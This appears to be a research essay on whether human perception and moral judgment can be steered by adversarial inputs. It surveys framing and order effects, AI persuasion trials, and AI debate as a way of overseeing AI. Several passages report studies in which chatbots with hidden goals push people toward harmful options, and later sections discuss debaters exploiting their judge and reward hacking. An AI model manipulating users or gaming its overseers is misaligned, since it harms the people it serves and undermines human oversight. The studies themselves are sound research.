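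For the test, the researchers chose target decisions that were unfair to certain groups. In the income task, the target was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman. In the reoffending task, it was "will reoffend" for every black defendant and "will not" for every white one. The 310 people who saw manipulated explanations received the same recommendations as 603 people who saw explanations from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP.

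Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing the groups' rates of false positives and false negatives. Manipulated explanations widened the gap in false positives on the income and reoffending tasks (p < 0.05) and the gap in false negatives on the biased-text task (p < 0.01). The evidence for the toxic-text task was weak (p < 0.1). Each task showed an effect on only one of the two measures, so the results are less uniform than the paper's claim that people are "easily influenced" implies.

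People rated the manipulated explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the standard ones. But each person saw only one kind, and might have noticed a difference if shown both. When the researchers used the same search to steer people toward decisions that were more likely to be correct, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

The search was meant to find a learned weakness, but it produced false information. It started from random numbers and had no access to the AI model, so its explanations did not describe how the model had reached its recommendation. Someone who believes such an explanation may be reasoning well from a false premise. The search also differs from an image attack, which makes a small change to a real photograph, because it invented all its evidence.

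### Chatbots with a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the language model GPT-4o talked to 233 people about imaginary decisions. The model was given written instructions, and the trial involved no search for weaknesses. Some people chose a product, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

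A neutral version of the chatbot had instructions to help the user. A manipulative version had a hidden goal of promoting one harmful option, and it earned 100 points for success and none if the user picked the good option. A third version had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics. All three received the user's scores on a short personality test.

| Chatbot | Shifted to a harmful option, products | Shifted to a harmful option, emotional problems |
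|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28% or 36% | 13% |
| Manipulative | 61% or 62% | 42% |
| Manipulative, with a list of tactics | 60% | 42% |

Two cells hold two figures because the paper's abstract and results section give different numbers. The effect is large with either figure, and the list of tactics did not detectably increase these rates. But the study had no group without a chatbot, and the neutral version often moved people to the good option, so the gap between groups combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The decisions were also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by trusting the chatbot.

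Here the chatbot influenced choices through persuasion with a concealed motive. It gave reasons in plain language, and most people found it helpful, although 13% to 29% of those who discussed products with a manipulative version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

Steering people's choices may not require concealment. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better whatever the person's tastes. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Choosing the worse fund was clearly an error, but it resulted from an open sales pitch.

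### Exploiting an error or changing the incentives

One way to tell whether a program exploited a person's weakness or prompted a reasonable response is to ask whether an attentive person with sound judgment would have made the same choice with the same information. If so, the program changed the evidence or the incentives and did not exploit an error.

| Experiment | What the program controlled | What fixes the right answer | Main lever |
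|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues, two squares | When each square paid | Nothing, since both squares held 25 rewards | Selective evidence, timed to fit people's habits |
| Dezfouli and colleagues, rare shape | The order of the shapes | The rule of the task | A learned weakness |
| Dezfouli and colleagues, trust game | Repayments | Nothing, without knowing what the trustee will do | Changed incentives, then broken trust |
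| Li and Yin | The stated reasons for a recommendation | The recorded outcome or label | False information, chosen by a search for weaknesses |
| Sabour and colleagues | A conversation | The researchers' design of the options | Persuasion with a hidden motive |
| Greubel and colleagues | A conversation | One fund is strictly better | Open persuasion |

In the two-square task, someone who has seen the target give a reward several times in a row and the other square give none has good reason to prefer the target. They also lose no rewards by preferring it, since always choosing either square would yield exactly 25. Q-learning has none of the usual human biases, but its adversary steered it about as far as the adversary for people steered them. Any learner that sees only the rewards of the option it picks can be steered by this kind of selective evidence.

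The trust game is similar. Investing more after a generous repayment is sensible with most partners, and the selfish adversary exploited this by repaying generously only while doing so was profitable. A person cheated in this way has misjudged the partner, but the judgment was based on the partner's own misleading repayments.

Altering a photograph gives someone much less power than the adversary had in the two-square task. The photograph is a single input, fixed before the viewer responds, and a faint perturbation adds nothing that should count as evidence of a cat. The adversary acted a hundred times, adjusted to each response, and controlled the rewards people were trying to obtain. The limit of 25 rewards per square constrained it much as a perturbation budget limits changes to pixels, but the rewards were still relevant to the choice.

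The task with the rare shape is the closest match to an adversarial example. The correct response to each shape stayed the same regardless of the order in which the shapes appeared, so every extra error was a genuine mistake. The adversary did not pay participants or tell them anything false. It also had the least power in this task, with no information about the person it was playing, and it caused about two extra errors in 350 trials.

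## Moral judgments that shift with irrelevant features

The wording of a moral question can change people's answers, even those of professional philosophers. In one experiment, philosophers chose between a safe rescue plan and a gamble with people's lives. 32% chose the gamble when the options stated how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when they stated how many would die, although the expected number of deaths was the same. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Moral judgments can also show order effects, in which people judge a case differently depending on which case they saw before it.

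Both kinds of effect can reveal a mistake even when no one knows the right answer. If two descriptions of an act differ only in morally irrelevant ways, the act can't be right under one and wrong under the other, so a person who gives both answers is wrong at least once. The hard part is showing that the differences are morally irrelevant.

### Two trolley cases in two orders

In a case called Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In a case called Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man in front of the boxcar, which kills him but slows it down. Both acts kill one person and save five, but many people accept flipping the switch, and most reject pushing the man.

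A common justification for treating the cases differently is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a side effect. In Push, the man's body stops the boxcar, whereas in Switch the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty.

According to Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), people who see Push first tend to call it bad, then call Switch similarly bad. People who see Switch first tend to accept it, but they don't go on to accept Push. The order therefore changes judgments of Switch much more than judgments of Push.

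In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether philosophers are less susceptible to order effects than other people. They compared philosophers with two groups of non-philosophers on trolley cases, cases about harmful acts and omissions, and cases about moral luck, such as two equally drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody. The order effects were about the same size in all three groups.

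The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. At the end of the experiment, 62% of those who had seen Switch first endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of cases so that both would influence responses in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among people with a philosophy PhD and a background in ethics, they were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel suggests that many philosophers judged the cases first and then chose a principle to fit their judgments.

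Three years later, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the trolley test with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. Everyone saw Switch and either Push or Drop, a version in which a lever drops the victim into the boxcar's path.

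| Case | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The researchers asked half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected their judgments just as much. This effect was no smaller among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it, or said they had held a stable opinion about it.

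Specialists in ethics were, if anything, more affected by the order of the cases than other philosophers were. When the specialists saw Switch first, 26% gave both cases the same rating, compared with 56% when they saw it second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but the results give no sign that expertise helped.

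In the glance experiment with altered photographs, people corrected most of their errors when they could look for longer. Extra time didn't help with the trolley cases. Perhaps this is because a longer look at a photograph reveals more detail, while the trolley participants already had all the information they would get. A minute or two is also very little time to think about a problem philosophers have debated for decades.

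The effect on principles did not recur in the later study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman had changed the other cases in the questionnaire, and only 66 philosophers took the version closest to the original, too few for a useful comparison. The evidence that order changes judgments of cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes people's principles.

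Order effects are hard to explain entirely as reasonable attempts to be consistent. A person who has just condemned Push may notice that Switch also kills one person to save five, and judge it more harshly. That would be a sensible response to a new comparison, but it's a less convincing explanation for the 77% of philosophers who already knew the trolley problem and had presumably made the comparison before. It also doesn't explain why people who start with Switch rarely extend their approval to Push.

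### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing effect comes from a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and respondents choose between two programs. In one wording, Program A will save 200 people, and Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other wording, 400 people will die under Program A, and under Program B there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

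Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose between a program that would save 200 of 600 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600, which also saves 200 on average. When the sure option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman included similar problems in their later study. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble in the "saved" wording and 79% in the "die" wording, compared with 43% and 83% of the other academics. Time to reflect again made no difference, nor did familiarity with framing effects.

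The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the two wordings may not mean the same thing. People might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the sure option is better in the first wording than in the second, so it makes sense to change one's answer.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts presumably knew the numbers were meant to be exact. They also showed each participant a second problem with the opposite wording. If the answers depended only on what the words mean, people should have responded to each wording the same way whether it came first or second. Instead, answers to the second problem were closer to an even split. They accept that someone might still find another rational explanation.

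*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same moral choice in positive and negative terms. When different people saw the two versions, their judgments differed by half a standard deviation on average (d = 0.50).

Published studies probably exaggerate the effect, because small studies with weak results are less likely to be published. McDonald and colleagues found fewer of these than expected, and suspiciously many results right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they filled in plausible values for the 93 results they estimated were missing, the effect fell to 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28).

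If people's attitudes to an act follow a bell curve in each group, and the line between approval and disapproval falls halfway between the two groups' averages, an effect of 0.50 would mean that about 60% of one group and 40% of the other approve. An effect of 0.22 would mean about 54% and 46%.

The meta-analysis covers fewer kinds of moral judgment than its size suggests. Of its about 240 results, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions of it, such as a different disaster or number of lives. The original problem produced a somewhat larger effect (0.55) than all the other scenarios together (0.46).

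The disease problem also may not measure moral judgment, since participants choose which program they favour rather than judge whether either is wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman treat the choice as a moral judgment because other people's lives are at stake. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, left the problem out of her analysis because choosing a course of action is different from evaluating it morally.

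### When a rating moves and when a verdict reverses

A change in average rating does not show how many people changed their minds about whether an act was wrong. Suppose ten people rate an act on the seven-point scale, where anything above 4 means "bad" and anything below 4 means "good". The table uses made-up ratings to show three ways a new wording could affect their answers.

| Ratings with the first wording | Ratings with the second wording | Change in average | Verdicts reversed |
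|---|---|---|---|
| All ten people give 5 | All ten give 6 | 5 to 6 | None |
| Eight give 5 and two give 1 | The eight still give 5, and the two give 6 | 4.2 to 5.2 | Two |
| Five give 3 and five give 5 | Each person switches to the other rating | 4 to 4 | Ten |

The average rises by one point in each of the first two rows, but only the second row includes reversals. In the third row, everyone reverses and the average stays the same.

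The trolley ratings are similarly ambiguous. The average for Push moved from 5.5 to 5.2, both on the "bad" side. The average for Switch crossed the neutral point, moving from 3.2 to 4.2, so some people who would have called the act good probably called it neutral or bad. We can't tell how many from the averages alone.

Demaree-Cotton tried to estimate how often framing reverses a verdict. In one experiment she cites, by Haidt and Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Participants rated the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% thought it was worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger. When the friend came first, 66% did. The difference is 22 points, so she estimates that 22% of people would have given a different answer in the other order and 78% the same one.

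Across the 30 statistically significant framing effects that Demaree-Cotton collected, an average of 80% of judgments would have stayed the same under a different framing (range 60% to 96%). She tentatively suggests that 80% is reliable enough for people to trust a moral intuition unless they have a specific reason to doubt it. She was replying to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without supporting arguments. He had suggested that a 45% chance of error would be too high.

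McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their answers. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would approve of an act under one wording and 40 under another. Perhaps 20 people would change from approval to disapproval and the other 80 wouldn't change. But the totals would be the same if 60 people approved only under the first wording and the other 40 only under the second, and then everyone would change.

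Demaree-Cotton's figure is therefore the smallest share of people who could have changed their judgment, and 80% is the largest share who could have kept it. The true numbers may be close to hers if few people respond to a wording in the opposite way from most. The minimum is much higher for the disease problem, where the gap between 32% and 79% implies that at least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently under the other wording.

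Some of Demaree-Cotton's largest effects may not come from irrelevant features. In one case, 19% of people thought that "you" had a duty to kill one prisoner to save others, but 53% thought so when the person was a man named Jim. She points out that people know much more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's, and some of that could matter morally. Several other large effects came from one study with only 25 people in each group.

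She also considers that several frames might act on the same judgment. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining someone's verdict, the chance that none of them did would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Nobody had tested whether such effects combine this way.

Researchers can count reversals by showing the same person both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021) and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. A complete count would also need a control group that answered the same version twice, because some people change their answers for no apparent reason. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that researchers had paid relatively little attention to how stable moral judgments are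 over time.

Framing can also matter when it doesn't reverse a judgment. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that framing creates a problem for moral philosophy even if it changes only how strongly people hold an intuition. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, argue that framing would be a problem even if it changed only a minority of judgments, and only slightly. How much inconsistency is acceptable depends partly on how much harm a wrong judgment could do.

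*Moral preference reversals* reports six studies, with 719 participants, that compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People judged the direct killing to be worse when they rated the acts separately, but judged the indirect killing to be worse when they evaluated the two together. A likely explanation is that the number of lives saved is easier to weigh when there is another number to compare it with. If so, the side-by-side comparison gave people useful information, and the separate ratings may be less reliable.

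### Defending an answer one did not give

Framing experiments change a question before people answer it, but in 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg published an experiment that changed it afterwards. Participants marked on a paper survey how much they agreed with moral statements. A hidden mechanism then replaced two of the statements with their opposites and left the marks where they were. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor people's email might now appear to have agreed that it should be allowed.

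The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and only 31% noticed both. Many of the others gave coherent arguments for the opposite of the position they had marked a few minutes earlier. The researchers call this choice blindness.

The result suggests that a fluent defence of a moral position is weak evidence that the person held it beforehand. This fits Schwitzgebel's suggestion that philosophers sometimes choose principles to justify judgments they have already made. But choice blindness is not a clear case of misjudging a moral question, because the participants' own marks on paper gave them false evidence about their earlier answers. Most people have no reason to suspect that the statements on a survey have changed since they answered it. Some may have assumed that they had misread the statement the first time.

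### Inconsistent advice and visible programmers

Chatbots can also sway moral judgments. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported that ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers when they asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. They then showed 767 Americans a trolley case and one of ChatGPT's answers, which argued for or against the sacrifice.

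Participants tended to agree with whichever advice they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most didn't notice that it had influenced them, and 80% said they would have given the same answer without it.

A good argument should change people's minds, so being influenced by an argument isn't in itself a mistake. But chance determined which argument each participant read, because the chatbot's position varied from one request to the next. Participants who saw only one answer could not have known this. The experiment therefore shows that arbitrary advice affects moral judgments, but not that people weighed it carelessly.

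In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether it matters who or what makes a moral decision. In August 2025, they asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Diverting the train would save the four but kill another miner on a side rail. Each participant read one of four versions.

| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
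|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot almost identically, but approval was eight to thirteen points lower when the description mentioned the robot's programmers than when it mentioned the robot alone. The size of the drop depended on the question and whether people were judging the robot or the engineers. The evidence is moderate. Chance alone would produce differences this large among the four versions in about 3% of experiments for the first question and 0.6% for the second, but several comparisons between individual versions were borderline.

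The feature that changed may be relevant. Chen and Xie suggest that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a rule for every future case, and that some people object to leaving such decisions to a machine. Both could be good reasons to judge the engineers more strictly. They are less convincing as reasons to judge the two robots differently, because every robot has a programmer, whether or not the description mentions one. Mentioning the engineers probably made people think about something they could have worked out themselves.

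The study also shows how much a verdict can depend on the exact question. Of the 333 people who said diverting the train was impermissible, 89 also said it should be diverted. Chen and Xie suggest that these people may have seen diverting the train as the best available choice but still a violation of a moral rule. If so, an experiment with only one of the two questions would have misrepresented their views.

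### A well-known effect that disappeared

Some reported influences on moral judgment have not held up. For example, many researchers claimed that disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell or a bitter taste, makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. If true, this would be a clear case of an irrelevant influence, because a smell has no bearing on whether an act was wrong.

In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 published and unpublished studies. The average effect of disgust on moral judgment was small (d = 0.11), and correcting for publication bias reduced it to −0.01. They regard even the uncorrected figure as an upper limit, because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have produced an effect. By then, several teams had also published failed replications of the original findings.

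The framing effect shrank much less under a correction for the same kind of bias, falling from 0.50 to 0.22. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, describes a similar contrast across psychology. Studies of priming, in which a subtle cue supposedly changes later behaviour, have failed to replicate on a large scale, while research on framing still looks reliable. The evidence now supports the claim that people respond to how a problem is described. Researchers once drew a broader conclusion from priming and framing, that almost anything can sway human judgment.

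### Effects that researchers thought of

In all these experiments, a researcher guessed what might influence people and then tested the guess. For example, someone suspected that "die" would affect people differently from "saved", wrote both versions and compared the answers. The attacks on images needed no such guess and produced changes that no person would have thought to try.

The known effects therefore don't show how far a search could shift moral judgments. Gaziv and colleagues' search found image changes that strongly affected people, although random changes of the same size did not. Moral judgments might have similar weaknesses that nobody has thought to look for. But researchers may also have already found the strongest effects, since they tested the wordings that seemed most likely to work.

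A search would need a surrogate model that predicts people's verdicts from the text of a dilemma. Li and Yin's search for misleading explanations came close, but it gave people false information. A search for framing effects would have to keep the facts the same, which would be hard to enforce. Researchers still disagree about whether "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" mean the same thing, and a program could produce thousands of rewordings that would each need to be checked for a change in meaning.

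## Whether the argument carries over from perception to values

Some people suspect that a program could search for weaknesses in human values, as programs have already done for perception. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has argued that an AI system trying to work out what people most want might in effect search for adversarial examples to their values. Even while trying to help, it could produce options that people can't resist, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

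Sohl-Dickstein similarly reasons from altered pictures to the fear that video, sound and text generated for one person could leave that person addicted or outraged. Both arguments rely on analogy, and some steps of the analogy have much better support than others.

### The steps of the argument

1. A judgment turns a rich input, such as a picture or a description of a dilemma, into a verdict.
2. Some changes to the input shift the verdict without bearing on the question.
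3. A search can find such changes.
4. The shift survives reflection.

A kind of change that meets all of these conditions is an exploitable direction. A search can find it, and it predictably shifts a judgment without altering anything that should affect that judgment.

| Step | Evidence from perception | Evidence about values | Standing for values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments turn inputs into verdicts | True of any picture task | True of any questionnaire | Shown, but only as a simplification |
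| Irrelevant changes shift verdicts | Faint perturbations moved forced comparisons by a few points | Wording and order move moral judgments | Shown for a few features, some of them disputed |
| A search can find such changes | Attacks on networks found changes that nobody would have guessed | No published search seems to have kept the facts of a dilemma fixed | Plausible but untested |
| The shift survives reflection | Most errors from a brief glance disappeared on a longer look, and some effects lasted | A minute or two of reflection did not reduce order effects | Untested for longer reflection |

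The simplification in the first row is harmless for a photograph shown briefly. It fits moral questions less well, because people can take a night to think, look things up and ask friends, all of which change the input. An attacker who controls one description of a dilemma therefore controls only part of what the person eventually considers.

Searching for adversarial examples is also harder with words than with pixels, because sentences have no equivalent of a limit on how much the pixels can change. The number of words changed is a poor measure of the change in meaning, since adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite may preserve it.

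*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, suggests that people may also have adversarial examples that are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can inspect a brain as they can a network. A surrogate model trained on people's answers avoids much of the expense, as Dezfouli and colleagues showed for simple choices.

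People disagree most about how much reflection helps. A common reply to Dai is that people can use explicit reasoning to notice when a quick reaction makes no sense. Dai accepts that this often protects people from each other's tricks. But he points out that intuition and reasoning can be wrong in the same direction, and he expects some arguments would mislead careful reasoning too.

There is little direct evidence either way. An example from the board game Go shows that skill and thinking ahead do not guarantee robustness. Researchers at FAR.AI trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a program that plays better than any person and looks many moves ahead. The adversary beat KataGo in 97% of their games. However, a person facing a strange moral argument can stop and ask for advice, which KataGo could not do.

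Even in perception, no known change to a picture clearly meets every condition. The changes with the strongest effects, from Gaziv and colleagues, may have turned the picture into one of something else. The changes used in the unhurried comparisons come closest, because a program found them, they were faint, and they worked without a time limit. But they shifted people's choices by only a few points, on a question with no correct answer.

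### What it would mean for values to be mistaken

One reader of Dai's argument asked how a person's values could have adversarial examples. When a network labels a panda a gibbon, people can say what the right answer was. If a person's own values are the standard, there seems to be no other standard by which they could be wrong. The reader accepted that values might be inconsistent or change over time, but saw these as separate problems.

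Dai replied that our value judgments probably make sense only for a limited range of situations and become more or less random outside it. He sees no reason to treat the random part as what someone really wants. The reader answered that he would be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than judge them randomly. If an argument then persuaded him to prefer one, it would probably have changed his beliefs about the situations, not his values.

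Dai partly agreed. He suggested that people apply their values to a mental model of a situation, and that the error may be in this model. For example, a charity that achieves little might appeal to whatever part of the mind estimates how much good an action does, leading a donor with sound values to overestimate the good the charity does.

Much of this disagreement comes from different standards of error. Suppose a program chooses the wording of an appeal, and someone who reads it gives money to charity A instead of charity B.

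| Standard | When the gift to A is a mistake | What the standard leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The donor falsely believed that A saves more lives | Disputes between people who agree on the facts |
| Consistency | The donor would have chosen B after reading the same facts in other words | Which of the two choices was wrong |
| Reflective endorsement | The donor would regret the gift after learning more and thinking it over | Which kind of reflection counts |
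| Moral truth | The donor ought to have given to B, whatever anyone thinks | How anyone could check |

The reader's challenge has most force against someone who accepts none of these standards. Anyone who thinks values should be consistent already accepts one way they can go wrong. Consistency is also the easiest standard to test, and the framing experiments tested it. But a person who sees only one wording never contradicts themselves, so the inconsistency may show up only when researchers compare groups that saw different wordings.

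Reflective endorsement fits many people's idea of manipulation better. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) contrasts a person's immediate, superficial wishes, which current training methods rely on, with their "extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 term for roughly what someone would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. But the order in which a person considers arguments might affect what they conclude. If so, there may be no single answer to what they would endorse, and whoever arranges the arguments could influence the result.

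Moral truth is the hardest standard to apply. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection made some human values "epistemically defective". Roughly, people would hold those values whether or not they were true. On this view, a person's judgment may be wrong before anyone tampers with it, and a trick could move them closer to the truth. For example, an appeal that exploits a quirk of wording might lead someone to give to the better charity.

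### How much a search could gain

Small irrelevant effects can add up to a larger one if someone can choose among many of them. As a made-up example, suppose a dilemma has many wordings that state the same facts, and people rate the act on a seven-point scale. Each wording shifts the average rating slightly up or down. If the shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, about two thirds of the wordings shift the rating by less than that.

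Someone who always picks the wording with the largest upward shift can expect to gain:

expected gain = σ · Eₙ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the shifts, and Eₙ is the average value of the largest of n independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Wordings to choose from | Eₙ | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.63 |
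| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.22 |

A gain of 0.81 points is nearly as large as the effect of order on the Switch case. It would mainly reverse the verdicts of people who were already close to neutral. The gains shrink as the search grows, since going from a thousand wordings to a million adds only 0.4 points.

The calculation assumes that the searcher knows which wording is best. If the scores come from a model whose predictions correlate at 0.3 with the true shifts, the expected gain falls to 0.3 × 0.81, or about 0.24 points. Asking people is more reliable, but having 25 people rate each of the thousand wordings takes 25,000 ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, each average would still typically be off by 0.3 points, which is more than most of the shifts. The winning wording would appear to gain about 1.3 points but would actually gain about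 0.5, because it won partly by luck.

It also assumes that the wordings' effects are independent, but a thousand versions of one paragraph that differ by a few words would probably have similar effects. If the effects of any two wordings had a correlation of 0.75, the best wording would beat the average one by only 0.4 points. The bell curve might also be inaccurate at its extremes, since there may be no neutral wording that shifts people by as much as 0.8 points.

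The most serious risk is that some wordings change the facts of the dilemma. Suppose ten of the thousand accidentally do so, and this adds one point to their shifts. The best of those ten would be expected to show a shift of about 1.4 points, so the search would almost always pick one of them. Irrelevant wording would then appear to have a strong influence, when people were actually responding to a different dilemma. The dispute over the true class of Gaziv and colleagues' pictures raises the same problem.

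The calculation may understate what an attacker could do, because it treats each wording as a random draw, and an attacker could instead build a wording from parts. Suppose a text has 20 places where either of two phrases would fit, and each choice moves the rating up or down by 0.056 points. The ratings of random combinations would again have a standard deviation of 0.25 points. If the effects add, choosing the better phrase in every place would raise the rating by 20 × 0.056, or about 1.1 points. Gradient attacks on images beat random noise for the same reason. With words, though, measuring each effect would take well over a thousand ratings per phrase.

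### Debate before a human judge

AI debate, a method of supervision that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, could lead to this kind of search as a side effect of training. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may know much less than they do, picks a winner. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives the core premise as "it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie".

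If the judge's choice decides which system gets a reward, training strengthens whatever wins. That should mostly be true statements and sound arguments if the premise holds, but otherwise it will be whatever persuades the judge. FAR.AI rates debate as having a high risk of exploitation because training directly rewards misleading the overseer.

A judge's low overall error rate gives limited protection against a debater that learns which arguments win. If the judge spots 95 of every 100 flawed arguments, the debater can keep using the other five. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

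*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested training by debate with an AI judge. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The researchers still think that exploiting the judge is "the default outcome" unless the rules restrict the debaters, and they caution that results may differ on tasks that involve value judgments.

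Nearly all the experiments with human judges use factual questions, because scoring the judges requires a known right answer. The 2025 study of debaters' beliefs used subjective questions, but its judges were AI models playing assigned characters. The debaters tended to defend the side the judge was likely to favour instead of the one they had endorsed beforehand. They were more persuasive when they argued for their prior view, but the judges rated their arguments against it higher for quality.

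### Why persuasion is not proof of a weakness

AI systems can already change people's political opinions more than skilled human persuaders can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. AI moved people 4.6 points further than these debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

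Opinions about policy depend on values as well as facts, so an experiment that changes these opinions could bear on whether values are exploitable. To show that they are, it would have to find that people responded to something irrelevant to the policy, and not just to good arguments.

AI's advantage probably comes from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12, and its advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared. They suggest several reasons why more claims may persuade more people. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Being persuaded in either way could be reasonable. Alternatively, people may treat the number of arguments as a sign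 of a strong case, which a persuader could exploit by adding weak arguments.

The results on accuracy are more worrying, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People who believe a false claim are wrong about the facts, but their values need not be at fault, as with Li and Yin's explanations. A test of values would keep the claims the same and let a program search over features such as their order or tone.

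### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Debate's safeguard is an opponent who can expose a trick. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In another group, a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

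The improvement is encouraging, but the final score of 57.6% is modest. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so the score could still reflect guessing. The 9-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be chance. The clearest result is that debate helped correct a group that started out wrong more often than right.

Other studies report mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims with 70.1% accuracy after a debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which assistance for human judges gave no overall advantage over talking to the model under evaluation. That model was already highly accurate, which left little room for improvement.

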